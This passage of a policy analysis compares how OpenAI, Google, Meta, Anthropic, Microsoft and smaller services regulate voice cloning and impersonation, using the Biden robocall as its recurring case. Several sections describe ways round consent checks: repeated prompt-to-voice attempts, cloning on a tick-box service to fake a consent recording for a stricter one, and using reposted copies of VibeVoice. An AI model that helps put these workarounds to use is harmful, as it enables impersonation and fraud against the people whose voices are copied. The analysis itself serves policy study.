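The hospital patient would have trouble with this system. She had lost her fluent speech, so she might not be able to read the phrase exactly as written, and even if she could, her voice might no longer match the one in the school video. OpenAI could make an exception for her, as it can for other partners, but the automatic check works best for people who can still speak in the voice they want to copy.

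### Voices from a description

OpenAI released prompt-to-voice to all API customers on 16 October 2026 (*Changelog*, 2026). It creates a voice from a written description, for example of a calm adult voice with an American accent and a smooth tone. OpenAI doesn't ask for a consent recording because the customer doesn't upload anyone's speech.

| | Voice from a recording | Voice from a description |
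|---|---|---|
| What the customer supplies | A consent recording and a speech sample | A written description |
| Check for consent | The two speakers must match | None, because there is no recording |
| Who can use it | Eligible customers, through the sales team | All API customers |
| Limit per organisation | 20 voices | 100 voices |
| Where the voice works | GPT-Live and several other speech interfaces | GPT-Live |

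In its guide, OpenAI tells customers to describe qualities such as accent, age, pitch and raspiness, and not to request an imitation of a named person, public figure or fictional character. It also forbids children's voices. A filter could easily catch a prompt that includes Scarlett Johansson's name, but a careful description of her voice that doesn't mention her would be much harder to catch.

A written description is a crude way to copy somebody, since thousands of people have a smooth, mid-range American voice. But a user can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has probability p of producing a voice that passes for the target, and that attempts are independent. With n attempts, the chance of at least one success is

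1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, using all 100 permitted voices gives a 63% chance. But p could be far smaller, and OpenAI's guide reports no test of it. Creating each voice is free, though, and the user pays only to hear it in a session.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a clause for this feature. Customers may not use the feature to reproduce any person's voice "without express consent and all necessary rights". They must also disclose that the speech is AI-generated, leave OpenAI's markers of AI origin in place and hold their own users to the same rules. The available version dates from 13 November, four weeks after the release, so it doesn't show whether the clause existed at release.

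This clause is stricter than the general policy because it has no condition about confusing people, so even a labelled reproduction of a stranger's voice breaks it. OpenAI likewise requires express consent to reproduce anyone's likeness when users upload images and videos. The service terms prevail over a customer's main agreement if the two conflict.

"Reproduce" is less clear when no recording is involved. A customer who describes a warm, slightly hoarse voice and by chance gets one like a famous actor's arguably hasn't reproduced the actor's voice. If he tried 80 versions until he got that likeness, he probably has. Because the finished voice would sound the same in either case, OpenAI would need to look at the prompts and the number of attempts to tell the two cases apart.

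OpenAI leaves the financial risk of prompt-to-voice with the customer. It normally promises to cover API customers, with some exceptions, if someone claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, but it excludes prompt-to-voice from that promise. A business that designs a voice like Sky's would have to handle an actor's legal claim without OpenAI's help.

Ordinary ChatGPT users don't get either feature. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the model as "designed for conversation, not voice impersonation", with predefined voices in ChatGPT and safeguards against imitating real people. The service terms also forbid users from distributing ChatGPT's spoken replies as standalone recordings. Since 31 July 2026, supported GPT-Live audio has carried a watermark that OpenAI's public verification tool can detect. This could identify the source of a fake without an outside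 analyst, if the watermark survives a telephone line, which caused problems for ElevenLabs' detector in the Biden case.

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI let every organisation using GPT-Live place outgoing calls through a telephone provider. A customer can therefore describe a voice and use it to phone people the same day, without recording anyone or speaking to the sales team. If the voice resembles a politician's, the customer has probably broken OpenAI's rules, but OpenAI has no consent recording to reject, so it would have to notice the resemblance or wait for a complaint.

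## Google, Meta and Anthropic: impersonation rules in general-purpose policies

In January 2024, Google, Meta and Anthropic all had rules that a fake message from the president would have broken, but their main policies had no rules specifically about voices. The versions in force in late 2026 still have none. Google and Meta have kept their 2023 impersonation wording almost unchanged, while Anthropic has rewritten its own. Google's rule depends on whether the user disclosed the imitation, and Meta's depends on whether the person imitated had agreed to it.

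### Google: impersonation without disclosure

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, dated 14 March 2023, prohibited generating content that "impersonates an individual (living or dead) without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". The rule covered only impersonation that was both undisclosed and intended to deceive, whether or not the individual had consented.

The rule requires disclosure of the imitation, so a company that copies an actor's voice over her objection complies if it labels every clip as synthetic. If she approves the clone but the company sells the result as a live reading, it breaks the rule despite her consent. A clause that depended only on consent would prohibit the first use and allow the second.

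Google's rule doesn't require permission, so it avoids the question of who can give permission for a dead person, which OpenAI's likeness clause leaves open. A documentary maker may recreate a dead politician's voice if she tells the audience. The word "individual" leaves out organisations, so a fake call from a bank, in a voice that imitates nobody in particular, would instead fall under Google's ban on scams.

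Steve Kramer's robocall met all three conditions, so Google didn't need new wording to prohibit something similar. Google next revised the policy on 17 December 2024, almost eleven months after the call. The impersonation clause in the revised *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has the same three conditions and differs from the earlier version only in grammar. A copy from August 2026 still has the same text and revision date.

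Google announced the revision in a short blog post, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Google said the update "does not introduce any new policies" and would not change enforcement. Its stated aims were simpler language, better categories and clearer examples. Google highlighted intimate images made without consent, phishing and malware, but did not mention cloned voices or elections.

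Some of the new wording could still apply to voice cloning. Google now gives "using personal data or biometrics without legally-required consent" as an example of violating other people's rights. This is the closest the policy comes to a consent clause for voices, but it protects a speaker only if the law counts her voice sample as personal or biometric data and requires her consent for that use.

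The revised policy also prohibits misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes" made to deceive. Kramer's script would break this rule even if it were read in a stock voice. Google may have had the 2024 elections in mind, but it didn't give that as a reason, and its 2023 policy already prohibited content intended to mislead.

Google also broadened its exceptions. In 2023, the policy mentioned scientific, educational, documentary and artistic purposes only in its rule on sexual content. Since December 2024, Google "may make exceptions" to any of the rules for such purposes, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. This could help satirists who don't want to label their imitations, although they can't be sure in advance that Google will agree.

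Google explains its enforcement on a help page also titled *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse, including "using someone's image without their consent". The page has no similar example for voices. Google can restrict users who repeatedly violate the policy from accessing its AI products or their whole Google account, and they can appeal.

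Google has not moved all its products to the new wording. In June 2026, its *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers models for medical software, still had the 2023 impersonation clause. This suggests that Google did not think the old clause had failed in 2024.

### What Google Cloud requires of the speaker

Google does require the speaker's consent when it sells voice cloning. In a post announcing custom voices, Google Cloud said it would review each proposed use and check that the voice actor had given adequate consent. To verify that the actor had produced the audio, customers also had to submit a recording of a sentence chosen by Google. Google's example began "I agree that my voice will be used". The procedure resembles Microsoft's, but because the post is undated, it's unclear whether Google had it before the robocall.

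A newer service, Instant Custom Voice, needs much less audio. The customer supplies a consent recording and a voice sample, each no longer than ten seconds, according to Google Cloud's Chinese-language instructions, *Chirp 3:即時 Custom Voice*. In the consent recording, the speaker claims to be "the owner of this voice" and consents to Google using it "to create a synthetic voice model". OpenAI requires almost the same phrase for its Custom Voices.

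Google's phrase names neither the speaker nor the customer, so it has the same gap as OpenAI's. Google also publishes the exact words in each supported language, which makes them easier to fake than a new sentence chosen for each customer. Google may have used a new sentence for each customer when it launched custom voices.

Google Cloud's voice-cloning instructions also require customers to request access to the feature. Google can therefore turn down a customer before any cloning happens, though a customer with a legitimate project could still upload someone's voice without permission.

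This procedure protects an actor who objects to a labelled clone better than the general policy does. The general policy allows the clone if the label is clear and the law doesn't require her consent, but the cloud service requires the customer to have a recording of her agreeing to it.

### Meta: the same sentence from Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta's main rule on impersonation is one line in the policies attached to its open-weight Llama models. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits "Impersonating another individual without consent, authorization, or legal right". The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) gives the release date as 18 July 2023, six months before the robocall. OpenAI adopted a similar phrase, "without consent or legal right", in January 2024.

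The line belongs to a list of ways to "intentionally deceive or mislead others". Read with that heading, it requires both deception and a lack of permission. A labelled clone of the voice of an actor who refused permission probably doesn't break it, because nobody is deceived. Her legal rights might bring the clone under another clause. If she approved the clone and somebody passed it off as a live reading, the impersonation line wouldn't apply either, but another line in the list would, because it prohibits representing the model's output as human-generated.

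Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3 contains the same impersonation line, as do its policies for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. So does a copy of the Llama 4 policy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences. Meta released all of these models after the robocall but didn't add a reference to voices, so the clause shows no sign of a response to the audio deepfakes of 2024.

Meta did name voices in the rules for one speech model. Meta's *Seamless Acceptable Use Policy* covers Seamless, which translates speech, and prohibits impersonating someone "by depiction of their voice or likeness" without consent, authorization or legal right. The policy is undated, so it doesn't show whether Meta wrote these words before the robocall. (Voicebox, the cloning model that Meta announced in 2023, had no public users to make rules for, because Meta kept it private.)

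The Seamless clause ends with "including non-consensual sexual imagery", which seems out of place in a policy for a speech translator. Meta probably reused wording drafted for several media. If so, the word "voice" may be weak evidence of how much thought Meta had given to voice cloning in particular. For a different model, Chameleon, Meta kept the general Llama line, which does not refer to voice or likeness.

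A person who clones his neighbour's voice to deceive her family has already impersonated her under the Llama wording. The Seamless wording adds "voice" to the clause, which makes the impersonation harder to dispute. If he says he only translated a speech she gave and never claimed to be her, Meta can answer that he depicted her voice.

The Seamless impersonation clause is longer than the Llama clause but narrower. It doesn't cover a forged email in the neighbour's name, because the email uses neither her voice nor her likeness, though the bans on fraud and disinformation do. The Llama clause covers both the email and the cloned voice.

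### Anthropic: posing as a human, then as a particular person

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells no voice-cloning service. Under Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective 15 September 2023, users could not "Impersonate a human by presenting results as human-generated" or use Claude's output to convince people that they were talking to a person. The policy had no separate rule against pretending to be a particular person, although Anthropic's list was much longer than OpenAI's in Klyman's survey.

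The omission probably made little difference. Someone who sends a fake message in a real person's name is usually also passing off AI output as human, so the general clause covered most impersonation. The policy separately prohibited scams, disinformation campaigns and violations of any person's rights. It also listed political campaigning as a prohibited business use, which would have applied to a consultant like Kramer.

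Anthropic announced its *Usage Policy* (2024) on 10 May 2024 and put it into effect on 6 June. The policy added a rule about particular people, which prohibited users from posing as "real entities", or inventing personas, to deceive others about where content came from, if they did so "without consent or legal right". Anthropic kept its rule against posing as a human. It also extended its political rules to every user and prohibited false information that discouraged people from taking part in an election.

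Of the changes these three companies made, this Anthropic update fits the timing of the robocall best. It came less than four months after the call and three months after Anthropic signed the Munich accord on election deepfakes. But Anthropic did not connect the update to the robocall. In *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), the company said it wanted clearer rules and that it considers changing laws and the growing capability of its models when it updates them. Its explanation of the election rules covered campaigning, voting machines and false information about candidates and election laws, but did not mention impersonation, deepfakes or New Hampshire.

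The election year is a reasonable explanation for the political clauses, but Anthropic may simply have borrowed a standard formula for the impersonation line. The words "without consent or legal right" match the clause OpenAI adopted before the robocall and are close to Meta's 2023 wording.

Anthropic's political rules may also have barred candidates from using Claude to impersonate themselves. Sumability's *Anthropic Sets Policy Restricting Political Use of Claude Chatbot* describes such a ban, but it is an undated summary of a news report and therefore weak evidence for the exact rule. The ban would resemble Microsoft's refusal to allow cloning of politicians' voices, even with their consent.

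Anthropic relaxed its political restrictions in September 2025. According to its *Usage policy update* (2025), users had complained that the ban on all campaign and lobbying content got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rules focused on deception, disruption and voter targeting. The announcement did not discuss impersonation.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026. It now prohibits impersonating "real individuals or entities" to falsely attribute content, to mislead audiences about its origin, or to convince people they are interacting with a human. The clause exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction".

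Some time after June 2024, Anthropic dropped the qualifier about consent and legal right from this clause. A candidate who approves an imitation of herself that misleads people about its source can no longer rely on that qualifier, nor can a comedian whose lawful parody is likely to fool people. Like Google's clause, Anthropic's now depends mainly on what the audience knows, but it also covers organisations.

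The current election rules look as if somebody wrote them with Kramer's call in mind. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to:

- generate automated calls or messages to voters at scale that conceal their artificial origin
- create content that falsely appears to come from a candidate, including "synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic"
- suppress turnout through deception or intimidation

Kramer's call did all of these things. But Anthropic gave more recent events as its reasons for the update. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Anthropic said that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its policy already prohibited this, it said, but the restrictions were scattered across several sections. The wording fits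 the robocall, but it came almost three years later, and the resemblance isn't enough to show that the call prompted it.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, the update also removed Anthropic's blanket ban on personalised voter targeting, so campaigns can use Claude to prepare voter information in different languages. A candidate could probably have an approved, clearly labelled clone of her voice read that information without breaking Anthropic's policy. She would still need a speech service that allowed it, and ElevenLabs banned political campaigning in 2024.

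### When a text model writes the script

Suppose Kramer had asked Claude to write his script and then sent it to Paul Carpenter, who made the recording with ElevenLabs. Claude would have handled only text, so a rule limited to generating cloned voices would not have applied to him. Kramer would still have broken Anthropic's current policy, because its prohibitions apply to what people use Claude for and cover contributing to harm as well as causing it directly.

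Anthropic would find the impersonation harder to notice than ElevenLabs would, because ElevenLabs can compare an uploaded voice with those of known candidates. Anthropic has no recording to compare, and Kramer's script never named Biden. A request for a message in the president's style would have revealed the impersonation. If Kramer had asked only for a folksy message telling Democrats to save their votes for November, Anthropic's systems might have recognised voter suppression but would have had little reason to suspect a cloned voice.

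A script for a private fraud can look even more ordinary. A novelist or someone teaching pensioners about scams could also write a script in which a grandson tells his grandmother that he has crashed his car and needs money. The policy prohibits using it in a real scam, but the writer's purpose may not be clear from the text alone.

Claude can also act as an agent, carrying out tasks with other software. It could write a script, upload a voice clip to a cloning service and send the result to a calling company. Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools and connected systems, and prohibits using Claude to circumvent "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services".

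This last rule could protect a speaker when the impersonation clause doesn't. If a user has an agent upload a stranger's voice and falsely confirm that she gave permission, he has arguably broken Anthropic's policy by evading the speech service's terms, even if he labels the finished clip. The rule protects her only if the speech service requires consent.

Programmers can also use Claude to build voice-cloning software. Anthropic's policy has no general ban on this, but it prohibits building tools designed for deceptive campaigns, including "scaled impersonation". The same code might serve an audiobook company or a fraud ring, so Anthropic would often have to judge the software's purpose from the rest of the project.

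A business could also connect Claude to a speech model and have it answer the phone in the founder's cloned voice. Anthropic requires consumer-facing chatbots and agents to disclose that they are AI, at least at the beginning of the session or in the product's interface. The business would therefore have to tell callers that they were talking to AI, but not whose voice they were hearing or whether the founder had agreed to its use.

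Google's and Meta's general rules could apply to a script too. Google prohibits impersonation without limiting the ban to any medium, and Meta's policy covers uses of Llama "related to" the deceptions it lists. The three policies differ more when the fake is less obviously harmful. In the table, the company's model wrote the script for each recording.

| Use of the recording | Google | Meta's Llama policies | Anthropic |
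|---|---|---|---|
| A fake message from a candidate telling people not to vote | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| A labelled clone of an actor who refused | Outside the impersonation clause | Probably outside the impersonation clause | Outside the impersonation clause, but evading a speech service's terms is banned |
| An approved clone passed off as a live reading | Banned if the user means to deceive | Outside the impersonation clause, but presenting the output as human-generated is banned | Probably banned |
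| A fake call from a bank in a stock voice | Banned as a scam | Banned as fraud | Banned as impersonation and as fraud |

Adding the word "voice" to the impersonation clauses would not help the actor in the second row, because the clauses would still require deception, which the label prevents. To protect her, a company has to make the lack of consent a violation in itself, as ElevenLabs did for uploads and Google Cloud does when a customer creates a voice.

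Naming voices makes a rule easier to find and apply. Google's enforcement page gives an example about using someone's image without consent, but an actor who reads it has to work out whether it also covers her voice. A reviewer handling her complaint would face the same uncertainty.

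## Smaller voice services and openly released speech models

Some speech services forbid users to clone a voice without the speaker's consent, even if they label the result. That rule protects the speaker only if the service can find out whether she agreed. In March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports published an assessment of six voice-cloning services, most of which relied on the user's word that the speaker had consented. Developers who release a speech model for download can check even less, because people run it on their own computers.

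### Six services and a ticked box

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* covers products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify let them do so once they ticked a box or made a similar statement confirming that they had the legal right. ElevenLabs had started blocking some candidates' voices a year earlier, but it still relied on users' honesty when they cloned the voices of ordinary people.

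Consumer Reports presumably had its employee's permission, so the researchers could tick the box truthfully, but the services had no way of knowing that. A scammer with a stranger's voicemail greeting would have gone through the same steps.

Descript and Resemble AI had slightly better safeguards. Descript made the researchers read and record a consent statement, but Consumer Reports considered this easy to bypass.

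Claburn, a reporter for The Register, wrote that Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked new users only for a name and an email address. Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify therefore didn't check the speaker's consent and barely checked the customer's identity. If one of them closed an account over a fake, the user could probably open another within minutes using a new email address.

Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the Consumer Reports study had a small sample, relied on information from the companies themselves, and got no response from some of them. The self-reporting probably matters most for the findings on what the companies did with customers' voice data, since the researchers could see the tick-boxes for themselves. But six products are too few to estimate how common tick-boxes are across the industry.

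Consumer Reports recommended having speakers record a unique consent statement and watermarking AI-generated audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). A unique statement is harder to fake than the fixed sentences that Microsoft and OpenAI use, but someone could still clone a voice on a service that only asks users to tick a consent box, then use the clone to record the statement for a stricter service.

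Watermarks could help close this gap. If services could detect each other's watermarks, a company that checks consent carefully could reject a consent recording generated with another company's software. Until then, it can still be deceived by fake recordings made with less careful services.

Consumer Reports also criticised services for not collecting identifying information from people who make voice clones, and argued that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. Its *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) asked the FTC to finalise its rule against impersonating individuals and to hold companies accountable when they knowingly facilitate fraud. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025) presented the findings to a Senate subcommittee that May and called for clearer rules on toolmakers' accountability.

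There is little sign that the study changed the services. ElevenLabs' 2026 policy offers a complaint form to people whose voices have been cloned, but that helps only after the clone exists. In 2026 the Consumer Federation of America drew up a complaint about Speechify, arguing that voice cloning and text-to-speech had drastically lowered the barriers to scams. The federation cited more than $7.7 billion in reported losses among older Americans in 2025. That figure covers reported scams and other internet crime of all kinds, so it doesn't show how much money went to callers using cloned voices.

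### LANDR's list and where its wording came from

A small company can base its rules on existing policies. LANDR, the Montreal music company, bans "unauthorized, deceptive or harmful impersonation" in its policy of January 2026. Its first example is copying a voice "without consent or legal right". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all used similar wording before. Companies evidently share phrases, but these are too short to show who copied whom.

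LANDR's policy overlaps with ElevenLabs' in enough other places that they probably have a common origin. Showing that LANDR copied the impersonation clause itself would still require finding the same clause in an ElevenLabs policy from before January 2026.

LANDR, a music business, also bars users from prompting its software to mimic a recording artist's voice, likeness or "identifiable characteristics" in a way that is likely to mislead people or suggest an endorsement. Unlike its general clause, which covers only intentional copying of a voice, this rule does not require intent, and it could also cover a distinctive way of singing.

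Another LANDR rule forbids users to enter any artist's real name or stage name in a prompt, whether the artist is living or dead. The rule is much easier to enforce than a consent clause, since LANDR can compare the prompt with a list of names. It is also rather crude, because read literally it stops a singer from typing her own name but does not stop someone else from carefully describing her voice without naming her.

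LANDR refuses some customers altogether, including anyone who works in political campaigning. This rule would have excluded Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the Biden robocall, but LANDR could have enforced it only if it had known his occupation.

### VibeVoice and its copies

Microsoft kept its VALL-E 2 speech model private in 2024. OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024) attributes that decision to worries about misuse such as voice impersonation. On 25 August 2025, however, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a speech model that anyone could download. It can copy a voice from a clip and generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers.

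Microsoft released VibeVoice under the MIT License, which lets people use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. It also published a much stricter list of uses that it considered out of scope. These included imitating a real person's voice without that person's explicit, recorded consent, whether for satire, advertising, ransom calls or getting past voice authentication.

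Few companies with paying customers had a consent rule that strict. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio*, Microsoft also barred disinformation and live voice conversion during calls. The model was supposed to add a hidden watermark and a spoken notice that AI had generated the audio.

Microsoft stated that it had not licensed the model for the uses on its list, but the MIT License does not limit what people may use the work for. In a dispute over an unauthorised clone, the person accused could cite the licence and Microsoft the list, and it's hard to say which a court would follow.

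Microsoft withdrew the code within eleven days. In a notice dated 5 September on its GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025), it said it had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not specify what they had done. In an earlier version of the notice, Microsoft said it would keep the repository disabled until it was confident that out-of-scope use was "no longer possible". It could not meet that condition for a model that people had already downloaded, and in the later version it said only that it had removed the text-to-speech code.

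Other developers had made a backup on 4 September. Their repository, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), offers the code and lets users train the model further on a new voice. *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, a converted copy of a larger version, was still online in August 2026 with sample code for cloning two speakers from reference clips.

In 2026, Microsoft's own page still linked to the smaller model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. By removing the code, Microsoft probably deterred people who wanted an official product with the company's support, but anyone who meant to ignore the list could use a copy.

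In December 2025, Microsoft released a second open speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, which restricts cloning through its design.

| | VibeVoice-TTS | VibeVoice-Realtime |
|---|---|---|
| Release | August 2025 | December 2025 |
| Where the voice comes from | A clip that the user supplies | Voices that Microsoft supplies in encoded form |
| How to get another voice | Supply another clip | Contact Microsoft |
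| Longest output | About 90 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| What Microsoft offered in 2026 | Weights, but no code or demo | Weights and a working demo |

Microsoft says it supplies the voices in encoded form to reduce the risk of deepfakes, so a user can't copy a neighbour's voice simply by giving the model a recording of her. OpenAI similarly limited Voice Engine to a few preset voices, but people can download Microsoft's model and modify it. A skilled programmer might still find a way to add new voices, though this would take more work than ignoring a list.

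In 2026 Microsoft gave the same advice about the risks of both models. It recommended them only for research and development, told users to obey the law and avoid misleading people, and called disclosure of AI use "best practice". It did not mention the speaker's consent in that advice.

### Are the restrictions enforceable?

Even if Microsoft found someone who had broken its rules, it might struggle to win a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, examined what AI developers could do about such violations under American law. They knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use.

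Their argument starts with copyright. A software licence lets people do something that copyright would otherwise forbid, such as copying a program, and the owner can attach conditions to that permission. If nobody owns a copyright in the work, people don't need permission to copy it, so they can ignore the conditions.

Henderson and Lemley think American copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. It covers only work by human authors, and although developers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. The law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are instructions for turning an input into an output.

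Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from the ones and zeros of ordinary software, which copyright protects even though people can't read them either. They answer this objection by arguing that a programmer wrote the software's original code and a machine translated it, whereas nobody wrote the weights. They accept that copyright probably covers the program that runs a model, but users can replace that program fairly easily, as the people who kept VibeVoice going found.

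Copyright in the output also gives developers little control over what happens to a cloned recording. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produced without creative input from a human author, and many developers disclaim ownership of the output or assign it to the user.

That leaves contract law. American courts accept a low standard for agreement to online terms, and clicking a button before a download is usually enough. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, which excludes anyone who gets a model from a copy without the terms or who, like Kramer, receives only the finished audio.

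Copyright law can also block a contract claim against someone who agreed to the terms. Federal law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and courts disagree about when a contract claim is. In 1996, a federal appeals court in Chicago allowed a company to enforce its software licence because a contract binds only those who agree to it. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court thought it was trying to control copying anyway.

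A rule against impersonation is more likely to hold up in court than a rule against copying or competing. Henderson and Lemley point out that impersonation concerns privacy and publicity rights, which are distinct from copyright. They expect that some very specific terms could survive if they have little to do with copying. A clause against cloning a person's voice without her consent seems to qualify.

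"Mirage" is too strong a word for ElevenLabs' consent rule when the company applies it to a customer who accepted the terms, but it fits Microsoft's list much better when somebody has downloaded VibeVoice from an unknown third party.

### Closing an account without going to court

A company that runs the model on its own servers can stop serving a customer without owning a copyright or proving that it lost money. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a political action committee supporting Dean Phillips, the candidate Kramer had worked for. The committee used OpenAI's model to build an imitation of Phillips that talked to voters. OpenAI cited its usage policies and banned the developer's account. The Washington Post reported the ban on 20 January 2024, the day before the robocall.

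To close an account, the company first has to notice the violation. This requires monitoring users, which sometimes intrudes on their privacy, and Henderson and Lemley found it unclear how much monitoring took place. The company also has to keep the person out, which is difficult if a new account requires only an email address. But if the person breaks through a login to get back in, the company has a stronger legal case than it would have over the original violation.

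Microsoft cannot cut off access for someone running VibeVoice on their own computer. The user has no account to close, and the model keeps working whatever Microsoft decides.

### What unenforceable terms can still do

Terms that a court might not enforce can still influence people who want to follow the rules. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers may use them as a signal, and that corporate users may comply to avoid a long and expensive lawsuit. They also cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's finding that people feel they should honor a contract even when the law wouldn't make them.

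This matters for voices because not everyone who copies one is a criminal. An audiobook publisher may honestly believe that it can use an actor's cloned voice as long as it says so on the cover. If its lawyer reads Microsoft's list and insists on a recorded agreement, the clause has protected the actor without any enforcement. It won't stop someone who plans to use a cloned voice for phone fraud.

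Henderson and Lemley warn against relying on this effect. Honest researchers may avoid testing a model because its terms forbid bypassing its safeguards, while people with worse intentions test it anyway. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 included such a ban, with no exception for good-faith research. Policymakers may also think that an unenforceable licence has dealt with a danger. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses to forbid.

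There is a good case for that view in voice cloning, but the clauses still have some use because they take little effort to write and legislatures are slow to act.

### Why the person copied usually cannot sue under the terms

The person whose voice was copied has the most reason to enforce a consent clause, but she is normally not a party to the contract. Courts sometimes let an outsider enforce a contract if the parties meant to give her that right, but companies can rule this out in their terms.

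LANDR states that its policy does not create a "private right of action on the part of any third party", and it keeps enforcement at its "sole discretion". If a LANDR customer copies a singer's voice, the singer can report the customer, and LANDR may suspend the account. If it doesn't, the singer can't sue the customer for breaking the policy or force LANDR to enforce it. LANDR also makes no commitment to remove objectionable material promptly.

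A person whose voice has been cloned needs a law that gives her rights of her own. In Tennessee, for example, she could rely on the ELVIS Act, which covers simulations of a person's voice. Elsewhere, she might have a claim under the right of publicity if somebody used the clone commercially. These laws can also apply to someone who downloaded a reposted copy of an open model and never accepted any terms. She still has to identify that user, and with an open model there may be no company with an account record to help her.

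## Why earlier lists did not name cloned voices, and what the new wording covers

When the Biden robocall went out in January 2024, several AI developers already had rules that covered cloned voices. Microsoft had required the speaker's permission since 2021, and ElevenLabs' terms almost certainly required it by 2023. Google, Meta and OpenAI had impersonation rules that didn't mention voices. Anthropic banned users from passing off AI output as human, which covered most impersonation, but it had no separate rule against posing as a particular person.

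The narrower question is therefore why companies that mainly made text models had banned impersonation, or something close to it, without specifying that copying a voice counts. They don't seem to have given a reason, so any explanation has to rest on what else they published at the time and on which companies behaved differently.

### Rules for computers that read and write

The simplest explanation is that developers listed misuses of their own products. In June 2022, three makers of language models, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, published *Joint recommendation for language model deployment*. They advised developers to prohibit material harm, "such as through spam, fraud, or astroturfing" (faking public support). Their one example of a high-risk use to prohibit was classifying people by protected characteristics. They did not mention voices or impersonation.

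Spam and astroturfing both depend on large amounts of cheap text, which the companies' language models could produce. The companies announced, "Computers that can read and write are here," in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), the post that introduced the advice. They were writing rules for models that handled text, so they had little reason to think about how a person sounds.

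OpenAI's rule changes followed its products in much the same way. In February 2021, the company clarified that developers could not build tweet and Instagram generators. It added information about code generation that August, and simplified its guidelines for copywriting and article writing the following January. AI21 Labs had a rule, quoted in Klyman's survey of usage policies, that users could not have its software post text without a human involved anywhere that more than 100 people might see it. The rule addresses programs that flood websites with text. It would not have covered Steve Kramer's robocall, because Kramer had the recording before he sent it out.

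The best evidence for this explanation is Microsoft, which publicly welcomed the 2022 advice 16 months after launching its own voice-cloning service. Microsoft obviously knew that people could misuse cloned voices. It put its rules on voices in the terms of the product that cloned them, and saw no need to ask for the same rules in advice on text models. Google does something similar today. Its general policy doesn't mention voices, but it has a consent requirement for customers of its cloning service.

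OpenAI's January 2024 rewrite is harder to explain this way. ChatGPT had been able to speak for almost four months, and OpenAI was privately testing custom voices with partners, yet the new impersonation clause didn't mention voices. The explanation still works if OpenAI wrote the clause around what ordinary users could do, since they could pick a preset voice but couldn't upload a clip of somebody else's. OpenAI named voices in its general policy in October 2025, when users were already putting real people into Sora 2 videos, and widened access to custom voices that December.

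Anthropic is an exception. It sells no voice-cloning service, but its 2026 election rules mention synthetic media. By then audio deepfakes were a familiar problem, and someone could use Claude to write the script for one.

### Lists arranged by purpose

How developers arranged their lists may also have mattered. In June 2022, OpenAI reorganised its guidelines into categories of applications, each with its own requirements. Someone working through such a list asks what each application is for, and may never ask whose identity it uses.

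In his survey, Klyman sorted prohibited content into explicit, fraudulent, abusive, deceptive and otherwise harmful material, and put impersonation in the deceptive group with disinformation. The grouping is his own, but Meta also listed impersonation among the ways to deceive others. If impersonation is a kind of deception, its victim is the person who believes it. The list then doesn't cover an actor whose voice is copied if the copy is clearly labeled, because nobody has been fooled.

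But most of the policies Klyman studied protected individuals in other ways, through rules on harassment and privacy. Developers who wanted to protect speakers could have added voices to their privacy rules, as OpenAI eventually did. Its likeness clause now appears in the same list as bans on facial recognition databases built without consent and on real-time biometric identification in public.

The arrangement of the lists therefore explains fairly well why early impersonation rules included so little about the speaker's consent. It doesn't explain why nobody thought of voices when writing the privacy rules, which is still better explained by the limits of the products.

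### A voice needs no signature

Text doesn't usually reveal who wrote it, so someone posing as a bank manager by email has to claim to be her, by signing her name or using an address that looks like hers. A ban on impersonation covers that claim. A voice identifies its owner without any such claim. Kramer's script never named Biden, but it became an impersonation of the president when Paul Carpenter turned it into speech in Biden's voice.

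Developers who were used to text may not have noticed that a cloned voice could deceive people without falsely stating who was speaking. There is little direct evidence for this explanation. The 2022 advice does not compare text with speech, and the difference may be much easier to see after the robocall.

It also doesn't show that the old wording was inadequate. People have long called entertainers who copy politicians' voices impersonators, so nobody reading Google's or Meta's rule would assume that voices were exempt. OpenAI's February 2023 rule on products that simulate another person even addressed imitation without a false claim.

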